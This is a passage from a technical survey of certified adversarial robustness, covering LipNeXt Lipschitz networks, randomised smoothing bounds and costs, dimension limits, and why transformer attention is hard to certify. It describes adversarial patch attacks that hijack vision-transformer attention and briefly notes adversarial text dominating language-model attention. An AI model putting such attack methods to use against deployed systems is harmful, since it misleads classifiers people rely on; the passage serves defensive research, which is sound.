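An exact certificate requires a score equal to the distance to the boundary, and the points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc. A piecewise linear network can only approximate an arc with short straight pieces, which takes extra units. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, two hidden units were enough to represent an ideal boundary. A network with 20 units certified more of the data, but it took 200 to certify nearly all of it. Training also favors approximating these arcs only around corners close to training inputs, so the network may fail to certify new inputs even when they are far from the boundary.

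Leino suggests using smooth activations, and proves that every boundary can be given exact certificates if the score can be any Lipschitz function. Randomised smoothing, which also imposes a Lipschitz limit, smooths the score automatically. We don't know how often sharp corners occur near real images, so we can't tell from the experiment how much accuracy smooth activations would add.

### LipNeXt

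Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra size, and orthogonal convolutions made them expensive to train. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a 1-Lipschitz design to between one and two billion parameters by removing the convolutions. They avoided attention too, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The network stores a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the image. Each block processes them as follows:

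1. It adds a learned value to each position, which helps the network tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels at each position using an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal shares going up, down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. It undoes the mixing with Rᵀ, then applies a second orthogonal matrix and adds a bias.
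5. It replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The absolute value serves the same purpose as GroupSort, since sorting a pair is equivalent to rotating it by 45 degrees, taking one absolute value and rotating back. After the last block, the network squares each channel's values, sums them over all positions and takes the square root. This operation is also 1-Lipschitz.

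Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem is slightly too broad, because on an image three pixels wide, a kernel with the single row (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves distances. It holds when the image is at least twice the kernel's width and height. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a shift preserves distances whether or not other kernels do.

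All the orthogonal matrices in the blocks are square, so manifold optimisation can train them. The exact rotation for each update is a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. Updates are usually small in large networks, and for a small update A the optimiser approximates the exponential as I + A + A²/2. It adds more terms for larger updates. The approximation leaves small errors, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps, it also returns to an earlier point and applies only half of the updates made since then, which steadies the training.

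On eight processors, the one-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while an earlier convolutional design with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt also trains in low precision, which saves time but may cause the computed network to exceed the limit.

Hu and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for a version with 256 million parameters.

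| Change to LipNeXt | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% |
| No shift | 53.6% |
| Shift every channel | 67.4% |
| No learned position values | 72.1% |
| No reset to orthogonal matrices | 72.3% |
| No half-step back | 72.4% |
| Absolute value on every channel | 72.5% |
| Sorting pairs instead of absolute values | 72.7% |

The shift matters most, because without it the blocks can't combine information from different positions. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel loses information about where things were. The other changes lowered certified accuracy by about one point or less, and the figures have no error bars. But each change also lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, so the small differences are probably not all due to chance.

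Making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth of a 2,048-channel network from 32 to 64 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.9%, and doubling the depth again brought no gain. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 21.1% to 22.4%.

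### What more data buys

On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, a larger network can have lower certified accuracy. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting. They then added diffusion-generated images to the larger network's training set.

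| L2 radius | Original images only | With generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 72/255 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| 108/255 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

The gain was largest at the largest radius. Brau and colleagues also cite Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

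## What can be proved by adding random noise to the input?

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a large model already trained in the ordinary way. Lipschitz networks are little help with such a model because their guarantee comes from specially built layers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the majority answer. The original network is called the base classifier, and the majority vote is the smoothed classifier. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier remains as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as before.

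### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, so each input number gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, is the noise level. The certificate depends on how often the base classifier gives the winning answer under this noise. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate it by sampling:

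1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that guess.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of that answer. The bound may be too high in at most 0.1% of runs.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with the L2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

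The second batch has to use new samples because a class that ranked first in the first batch partly by luck would look more common in that batch than it is.

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a winning probability of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so a winning probability of 0.99 with a noise level of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

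### The worst possible base classifier

Suppose the base classifier outputs A with probability p on noisy copies of x, and an attacker then moves x by δ. The distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. We know only that the region where the base classifier outputs A has probability p under the original distribution. In the worst case, that region has the lowest probability under the shifted distribution that is consistent with p.

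We find that worst case by comparing the two clouds' densities at each point. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of new density to old depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst region therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, with just enough of them to hold a share p of the old cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics makes this argument rigorous. The resulting region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

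The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the attacker's move it is closer by ‖δ‖, the L2 length of the change, so the probability of A is now

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius in step 4. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The toy classifier from the first section is itself a half-space. The point (3, 1) is 1.6 from its boundary, or 3.2 standard deviations at a noise level of 0.5. The classifier therefore labels 99.93% of noisy copies A, and the formula gives 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, the exact distance. With 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on p would typically be about 99.90%, which gives a certified radius of about 1.55.

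Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the same probabilities. For any longer perturbation, some half-space classifier fits those probabilities but changes its answer. Two earlier proofs, one based on differential privacy and the other on information theory, gave smaller radii.

### A Lipschitz limit for any model

The same argument shows that smoothing imposes a Lipschitz limit. Let p(x) be the probability of answer A at x, and define a transformed score s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)). Applying Φ⁻¹ to the worst-case probability gives

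s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Swapping the two points gives the same inequality in the other direction, so s changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ between them. The Lipschitz constant of s is therefore at most 1/σ, no matter how steep or discontinuous the base classifier is.

The full theorem follows for any number of classes. As the input moves a distance r, the winner's transformed score falls by at most r/σ and the runner-up's rises by at most r/σ. They cannot meet before

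r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the two classes' probabilities. In practice, Cohen and colleagues replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula in the algorithm. The theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic (a later section covers what rounding does to it).

### What the votes cost

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer and the allowed error probability is 0.001, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ, so at a noise level of 0.5 no image can get a certified radius above about 1.9. Raising the limit to 4σ takes a unanimous vote of about 218,000 copies, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million.

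Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Prediction without a certificate is faster. An ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make abstention more likely by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

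Smoothing can't give an absolute guarantee, because no finite number of votes brings the probability of a false certificate to zero. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance makes it unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. They also argue that a lower chance needs many more samples, but with the same 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

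Many inputs need fewer than 100,000 votes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence bounds that remain valid no matter how often they are checked, so the procedure can stop as soon as the result is clear.

Other methods save more by weakening the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the count with a cheap test, such as whether the top score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs. On average, the test then approves an input whose answer an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time. In the simplest version, the smoothing theorem is applied to this error rate. At a radius of 0.14 and a noise level of 0.5, the rate on clean inputs has to be at most

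Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%.

On ImageNet, the test certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 model runs per image. Both methods used 50 runs to find the majority answer, but the test then needed only one more run instead of 1,950, for a total of 51. The test's guarantee is an average over inputs and doesn't cover any particular one, so an attacker who can choose inputs could concentrate on those where the test fails.

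*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the noisy runs by treating the network as linear around the input. The method uses this approximation to estimate how noise spreads through the scores, then fits a simple distribution and samples from it. This reduced the computation needed for certification by nearly ten times, and by up to 494 times on small devices. However, the confidence bound covers only errors in sampling from the fitted distribution, so the certificate also depends on a separate argument that the distribution is accurate. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at a noise level of 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of about 28.

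### Votes that someone has thrown away

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then return a false radius. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, that class has only 9% of all copies. The theorem applies to the 9%, because the share of discarded copies can vary with the input.

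Their counterexample has a single input number and a noise level of 1. The base classifier answers A below zero and B above it, and the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies survive and vote A, while 13.6% survive and vote B. A therefore has 57.6% of the surviving votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the boundary is at zero, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all copies gives the correct radius:

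½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues also found actual label changes within radii wrongly certified for a published filter. Discarding votes is harmless if the kept region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region in the counterexample is not convex because it has a gap in the middle. For filters whose kept region is not convex, counting discarded copies in the total always gives a valid certificate and needs no extra model runs.

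### Removing the noise first

Raising the noise level allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier had 67% standard accuracy at a noise level of 0.25 and 44% at a level of 1.

Another approach is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary network. In 2022, Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, so neither part needed retraining. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

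A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in mixtures of the form √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1 and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a series of steps. Dividing the mixture by √a leaves the image plus noise of level √((1 − a)/a), so the procedure uses the step where this level matches σ. If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The procedure multiplies the noisy copy by √a, runs the model once to estimate the noise, subtracts the estimated noise and rescales the result. Denoising through every remaining step would be slower and could accumulate errors.

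The cleaned image is the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate, so when σ is large, it can look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning the classifier on cleaned images. Hedayatnia and colleagues used an attack to find noise whose cleaned image confuses the classifier, and trained on those images instead. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

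| L2 radius | Trained on noise (2019) | Diffusion, ready-made classifier | Diffusion, ordinary fine-tuning | Diffusion, fine-tuning against attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage point is one image and small differences mean little. They also used a newer classifier than the 2019 one, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. At a radius of 3, the results are close to the sampling limit, because with 10,000 votes and a noise level of 1, an image qualifies only if it has three or fewer dissenting votes.

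On CIFAR-10, denoising helped only at larger radii. At a radius of 0.25, the denoising method of Hedayatnia and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 74.9% for a classifier trained on attacks against its own smoothed version. At a radius of 1, the denoising method reached 46.6% and the other classifier 39.6%.

Later work tries to improve the denoiser or do without it. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to the input over many steps and use tools from differential privacy to bound an attack's combined effect across all the steps. This improved standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a model on linked noisy and clean images, and outperforms classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation diffusion needs.

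Smoothing certifies a larger share of large images than Lipschitz networks do. Even the 2019 version certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, while LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters, certified 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one model run per image, and its certificates don't depend on random sampling.

### The dimension barrier

All these radii are L2 distances. If an attacker may change each of d input numbers by up to ε, the total change can have an L2 length of ε√d, so an L2 radius must be divided by √d to give an L-infinity radius. The usual L-infinity target is 8/255. An L2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness to changes of only 4.6/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers, and 0.66/255 for ImageNet images with 150,528 numbers.

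Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could avoid this loss. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each input number gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the input numbers and compares the total with thresholds. Changing all d numbers by ε moves the total by dε, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, so an attack can succeed with an ε of roughly σ/√d.

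Their theorem limits the L-infinity radius to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet when the winning and runner-up probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the noise level is 0.5. Gaussian noise achieves 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76/255 on ImageNet. The theorem leaves room for improvement on small images, but it rules out certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet at this noise level.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise distribution that certifies a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to the input dimension d, for 99% of the input numbers. They conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the certified radius by √d is almost the best method. This is true of how the noise grows with d, but the constants in their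 bound are loose. To certify 8/255 on ImageNet when the vote is split 75% to 25%, the bound requires an average noise level of about 0.6, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result, which holds even if the noise depends on the input. The theorem covers two-class problems and certificates that use only the probability of the winning answer. It also requires the noise to leave enough information that some base classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at least one unit apart. Under these conditions, the certified L-infinity radius for d-dimensional inputs is at most a constant divided by √d.

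The last requirement is quite demanding under L-infinity distance, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 moves a photograph one unit, and an animal classifier's output need not depend on that change. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise level to a quarter, so an image with 16 times as many pixels might tolerate four times the noise. Its L2 radius would then grow as fast as √d, and its L-infinity radius wouldn't shrink.

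Current image sizes fall far short of this ideal. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 12.2, which in turn requires a noise level of at least 3.2 with 100,000 votes. The 2019 classifier's accuracy had already dropped to 44% at a noise level of 1.

The shape of the noise matters for L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all input numbers. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 25% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for an earlier method. For L2 distance, none of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise.

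One way to avoid the barrier is to measure more than the winning probability. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method that does this but is about 100 times slower. They also note that their theorem does not rule out a better method for problems with many classes, although current certificates compare only two classes at a time and so face the same limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adds noise in a space with fewer dimensions and proves that this still certifies the full image. Its certificate is an L2 radius, so converting it to an L-infinity guarantee still requires dividing by √d.

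## Why is attention sensitive to small changes and hard to certify?

Randomised smoothing also works on transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, but methods that analyse the network's internals have more trouble with them. Brau and colleagues note that every standard layer has a finite Lipschitz constant except attention, the step where a transformer combines information from different parts of its input.

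### Queries, keys and values

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute the output for token i, it first gives every token j a score:

s_j = (query of i · key of j) / √k,

where k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

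a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The output for token i is the average of all n values, using these weights. A layer runs several heads side by side and combines their outputs.

A small example shows how sensitive an attention head can be. Each token is a single number, all three matrices equal 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The table gives the first token's attention weights and output as that token moves away from 0.

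| First token | Weight on itself | Weight on 10 | Weight on −10 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 5.76 |

A change of 0.01 moves the output by 0.67, which is 67 times as much. If the other two tokens are t and −t and the first token is x, the output is

(x e^(x²) + t e^(tx) − t e^(−tx)) / (e^(x²) + e^(tx) + e^(−tx)),

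and its slope at x = 0 is 1/3 + 2t²/3. That is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. It has no upper limit, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every input.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this for dot-product attention in general. Part of the slope is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is 2t²/3 in the example. When a token is zero, its scores are all zero, so it gives every token the same weight, however far apart they are. Moving that token slightly then shifts the weights quickly towards one side. Adding constants to the queries and keys does not prevent this.

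### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Transformers normally rescale each token before attention, which keeps its L2 length below some limit R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a head with n such tokens is at most

√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here V is the value matrix, A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √k, and ‖ ‖ is the spectral norm. With R = 10, the bound for the three-token head is about 625. This is much larger than 67, but it has to cover every arrangement of three tokens of size up to R. The bound grows roughly with the square of the token size and the square root of the number of tokens.

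The growth with √n happens because many tokens can give most of their weight to the same one. If all n tokens do so and the values are the tokens themselves, moving that one token by δ moves all n outputs by about δ, for a total L2 change of about √n × δ. Castin and colleagues showed that the worst case does grow this fast at the lengths that the older language models BERT and GPT-2 can handle. Another bound does not depend on n but grows exponentially with R². For the three-token head, it is about 10⁸⁹.

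The constant usually grew more slowly on ordinary text. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the constant. It grew with the square root of the length only on inputs designed to make it large. The trained GPT-2 was an exception, with a constant that sometimes grew faster than the square root on ordinary text, apparently because the size of its token vectors varied with the length of the passage.

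### Patches that draw attention to themselves

An attacker can use the same effect by creating one token that receives most of every other token's attention weight. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) did this by replacing a 16 × 16 pixel square in the top left corner of a photograph, which is exactly one token for the transformers tested. The attacker could draw anything in the square, so the change was visible, but it covered only 0.5% of a standard image.

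In trained image transformers, the queries tend to cluster together, and so do the keys, but the two clusters are far apart. Moving one key towards the queries can therefore make it the best match for nearly all of them. Training makes this easier by enlarging the product of the query and key matrices. In the first layer of one model, training raised the product's spectral norm from 0.8 to 61.

Ordinary gradient attacks mostly miss this weakness. When one softmax weight is near 1 and the rest are near 0, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. The gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the attacks mainly targeted the values. Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the attack that directly raises the patch's scores before the softmax. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ViT and DeiT are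 image transformers, and the patch covers 0.17% of the larger images.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary patch attack | With the attention term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ordinary attack was already very effective, so these figures are only moderate evidence that the attention weights cause the vulnerability. Results for DETR, a system that locates objects in photographs, are stronger evidence. One attack was designed only to redirect DETR's first attention layer towards a patch in the corner of the picture, without targeting the final answer. It lowered one version's score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, while an ordinary attack on the final answer lowered it only to 31.8. The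 score left out boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was stopping DETR from finding objects elsewhere. The effect was weaker on smaller versions, where redirecting attention alone sometimes worked no better than the ordinary attack.

Adversarial text can likewise dominate a language model's attention, but *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that this depends on where the text appears in the prompt.

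### Are transformers less robust than convolutional networks?

The patch results seem to show that transformers are more fragile than CNNs, but several earlier comparisons found the opposite. Many of these comparisons used networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size. Both had about 77% accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training, and both fell to 0% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

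Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer and a ResNet. Under AutoAttack, the transformer had 35.5% accuracy and the ResNet had 26.4%. The transformer used GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, and when they put GELU into the ResNet, its accuracy rose to 35.5% too.

Another test used an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto an image. After ordinary training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet 19.7%. The transformer's training had included images altered in various ways, some with pieces of other images pasted in. Training the ResNet with a similar mix raised its accuracy under the attack to 52.4%.

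This result agrees with the finding of Paiton and colleagues that training affects decision boundaries more than architecture does. It does not rule out a special weakness in attention, because the patches were not designed to attract it. Lovisotto and colleagues did design patches to attract attention, but they compared networks that had not been trained the same way, and they note that a patch in the centre might have hurt the ResNet more. A fair test would need networks trained the same way and attacks suited to each architecture.

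### Why products are hard to bound

Certifying a transformer is harder than attacking it. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both can vary. Linear bound propagation has to enclose each product between two planes. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so any plane above it must have a height of at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the true product is 0.

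These errors add up. If one part of a network adds xy and another subtracts it, the total is always 0, but bounding each part separately gives an upper bound of at least 2. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that every method that bounds one operation at a time has this problem, whatever surfaces it uses.

The rescaling step before attention is an extreme case. It computes the variance of the numbers that represent a token (768 in GPT-2 small). A change of fixed L2 length can fall almost entirely on any one of these numbers, but it can't fall that heavily on all of them at once. Bounding each number separately ignores this limit and so overstates the largest second-order effect on the variance by a factor of 767.

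Existing transformer verifiers also give no guarantee of how loose their bounds are, so a weak certificate might mean that the model is fragile or only that the verifier's bounds are loose. Ataei tried to distinguish these cases for a single attention head. The certificate bounds one number computed linearly from the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the margin between two possible next words.

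### Which part makes the problem hard

The softmax is easy to handle on its own, although it looks like the difficult part. Suppose the values are 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anything from −1 to 1. Raising a score increases the output if that token's value is above the current average, and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when some number of the largest values get the highest score and the rest get the lowest. Setting only the first score to 1 and the others to −1 gives an output of 2.47, and setting the first two to 1 gives 1.87, so the maximum is 2.47. With n tokens there are only n + 1 cases to check.

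The difficulty comes from the product of query and key. Suppose an attacker can set every number in two tokens anywhere between −1 and 1, where one token supplies the query and the other supplies the key. The score is linear in each token when the other is fixed, so the highest score occurs when every number is −1 or 1. With 50 numbers in each token, this leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Ataei proved that the general problem is NP-hard, even with only two tokens and fixed values. The proof encodes maximum cut, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. When the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no fast method can always even approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

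Both results apply when the attacker can change each number independently within its own range, as under L-infinity distance. Under L2 distance, the two-token case with fixed values and tokens centred on zero is easy, because the highest score is the product of a spectral norm and the two radii. Nobody has settled the L2 problem for more tokens or varying values.

If the query is fixed, the exact worst case becomes easy to compute. Each score then depends on only one token. Write h_j for token j's contribution to the number of interest. The output exceeds a target λ exactly when

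e^(s_1)(h_1 − λ) + … + e^(s_n)(h_n − λ) > 0.

No two terms share a varying token, so a computer can maximise each term separately, add the results and adjust λ until the total is zero. This method gives the exact worst case and an input that produces it, and took a median of 0.13 seconds per head on GPT-2 small. It also works when the query varies, provided each token has a short list of replacements, such as synonyms. The computer then solves one problem for each candidate query instead of trying every combination of words.

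### A conic certificate for one head

When the query can vary continuously, Ataei uses a relaxation. The simplest relaxation bounds the weights and the values separately, ignoring how they vary together. Suppose one token has score u and value 1 − u, where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and a second token has score 0 and value 0. The output is highest at u = −0.1, where the first token has value 1.1 and weight 0.475, so the output is 0.523. Separate bounds pair the value 1.1 with the highest possible weight, 0.525, so the upper bound is 0.577. The error of 0.055 is slightly larger than the output's whole range, 0.05. Halving the allowed change in u roughly halves both the error and the range, so the bound remains about as loose relative to the change an attacker can cause.

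The conic certificate tracks the connection by treating the products of attention weights and token changes as variables and arranging them in a matrix with the other products. For any real input, this matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), and the certificate requires the same of the relaxed version. The certificate also has to relate each weight a to its logarithm t, which it gets from the scores. The exact relation is a = eᵗ, but the relaxation allows a to lie anywhere between that curve and the straight line joining its ends, much as the triangle relaxation does for ReLU.

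The largest gap between the curve and the line shrinks with the square of the range of t. Ataei proved that the error of the whole certificate also shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, and that this relaxation can't achieve a faster rate in general. The relaxation is called conic because its constraints describe cones, convex shapes that standard solvers can handle. Solvers return approximate answers, and in an early trial 230 of about 60,000 supposed upper bounds were below values that the head could reach. The final method corrects for solver and rounding errors, so its bounds remain valid.

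The main tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. The table gives each method's median error as a fraction of the output's range. The radius is a fraction of each token's L2 length. CROWN and α-CROWN are the bound propagation methods described earlier.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
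| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than bound propagation in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Errors are measured against the exact worst case when the query is fixed, but against the worst input a search could find when it varies, so the true errors for varying queries may be smaller. Bound propagation's errors also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, but they were larger than the conic certificate's by a factor that stayed nearly constant for fixed queries and grew with the radius for varying ones.

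The certificate is accurate mainly for very small changes, below about 0.4% of a token's length. Beyond that, any of several tokens can have the largest weight, and the bound loosens. Branch and bound tightens it by splitting the possible scores into ranges. On one prompt at a radius of 1%, up to 24 solver runs per head reduced the median error from 8.7% to 2.0%.

The conic certificate is also slow. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per head, while the conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and five tokens to attend to. With 13 tokens, it took 382 seconds. Ataei describes a smaller relaxation whose size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

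Each of these certificates covers only one head. They do not prove that GPT-2's next word stays the same, because a change also passes through other heads and layers. They also apply to perturbations of the rescaled tokens that enter the head, not to changes in the text. Extending the proof through several layers would require bounds on everything in between, and bound propagation is very loose there. For the nonlinear effect of one GPT-2 block on a head in the next, the theory predicts that bounds on single operations will be too large by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's bounds were slightly looser than that.

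### Attention with a Lipschitz limit

A designer can avoid the problem by leaving attention out, as LipNeXt does, or can change attention so that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix for both. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, so they can't make the output change quickly. In the three-token example, the slope at zero becomes

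(1 + 4t²e^(−t²)) / (1 + 2e^(−t²)).

This never exceeds about 1.65, and at t = 10 it is almost exactly 1.

The constant still depends on the number of tokens n. The proven bound grows with log n under L-infinity distance and with √n log n under L2 distance. Dividing a layer's output by the L-infinity bound limits the layer's constant to 1 but makes the layer less expressive. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on loss, where lower is better, in a small language-modelling task.

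| Attention | Loss with 2 layers | Best loss | Layers at best loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
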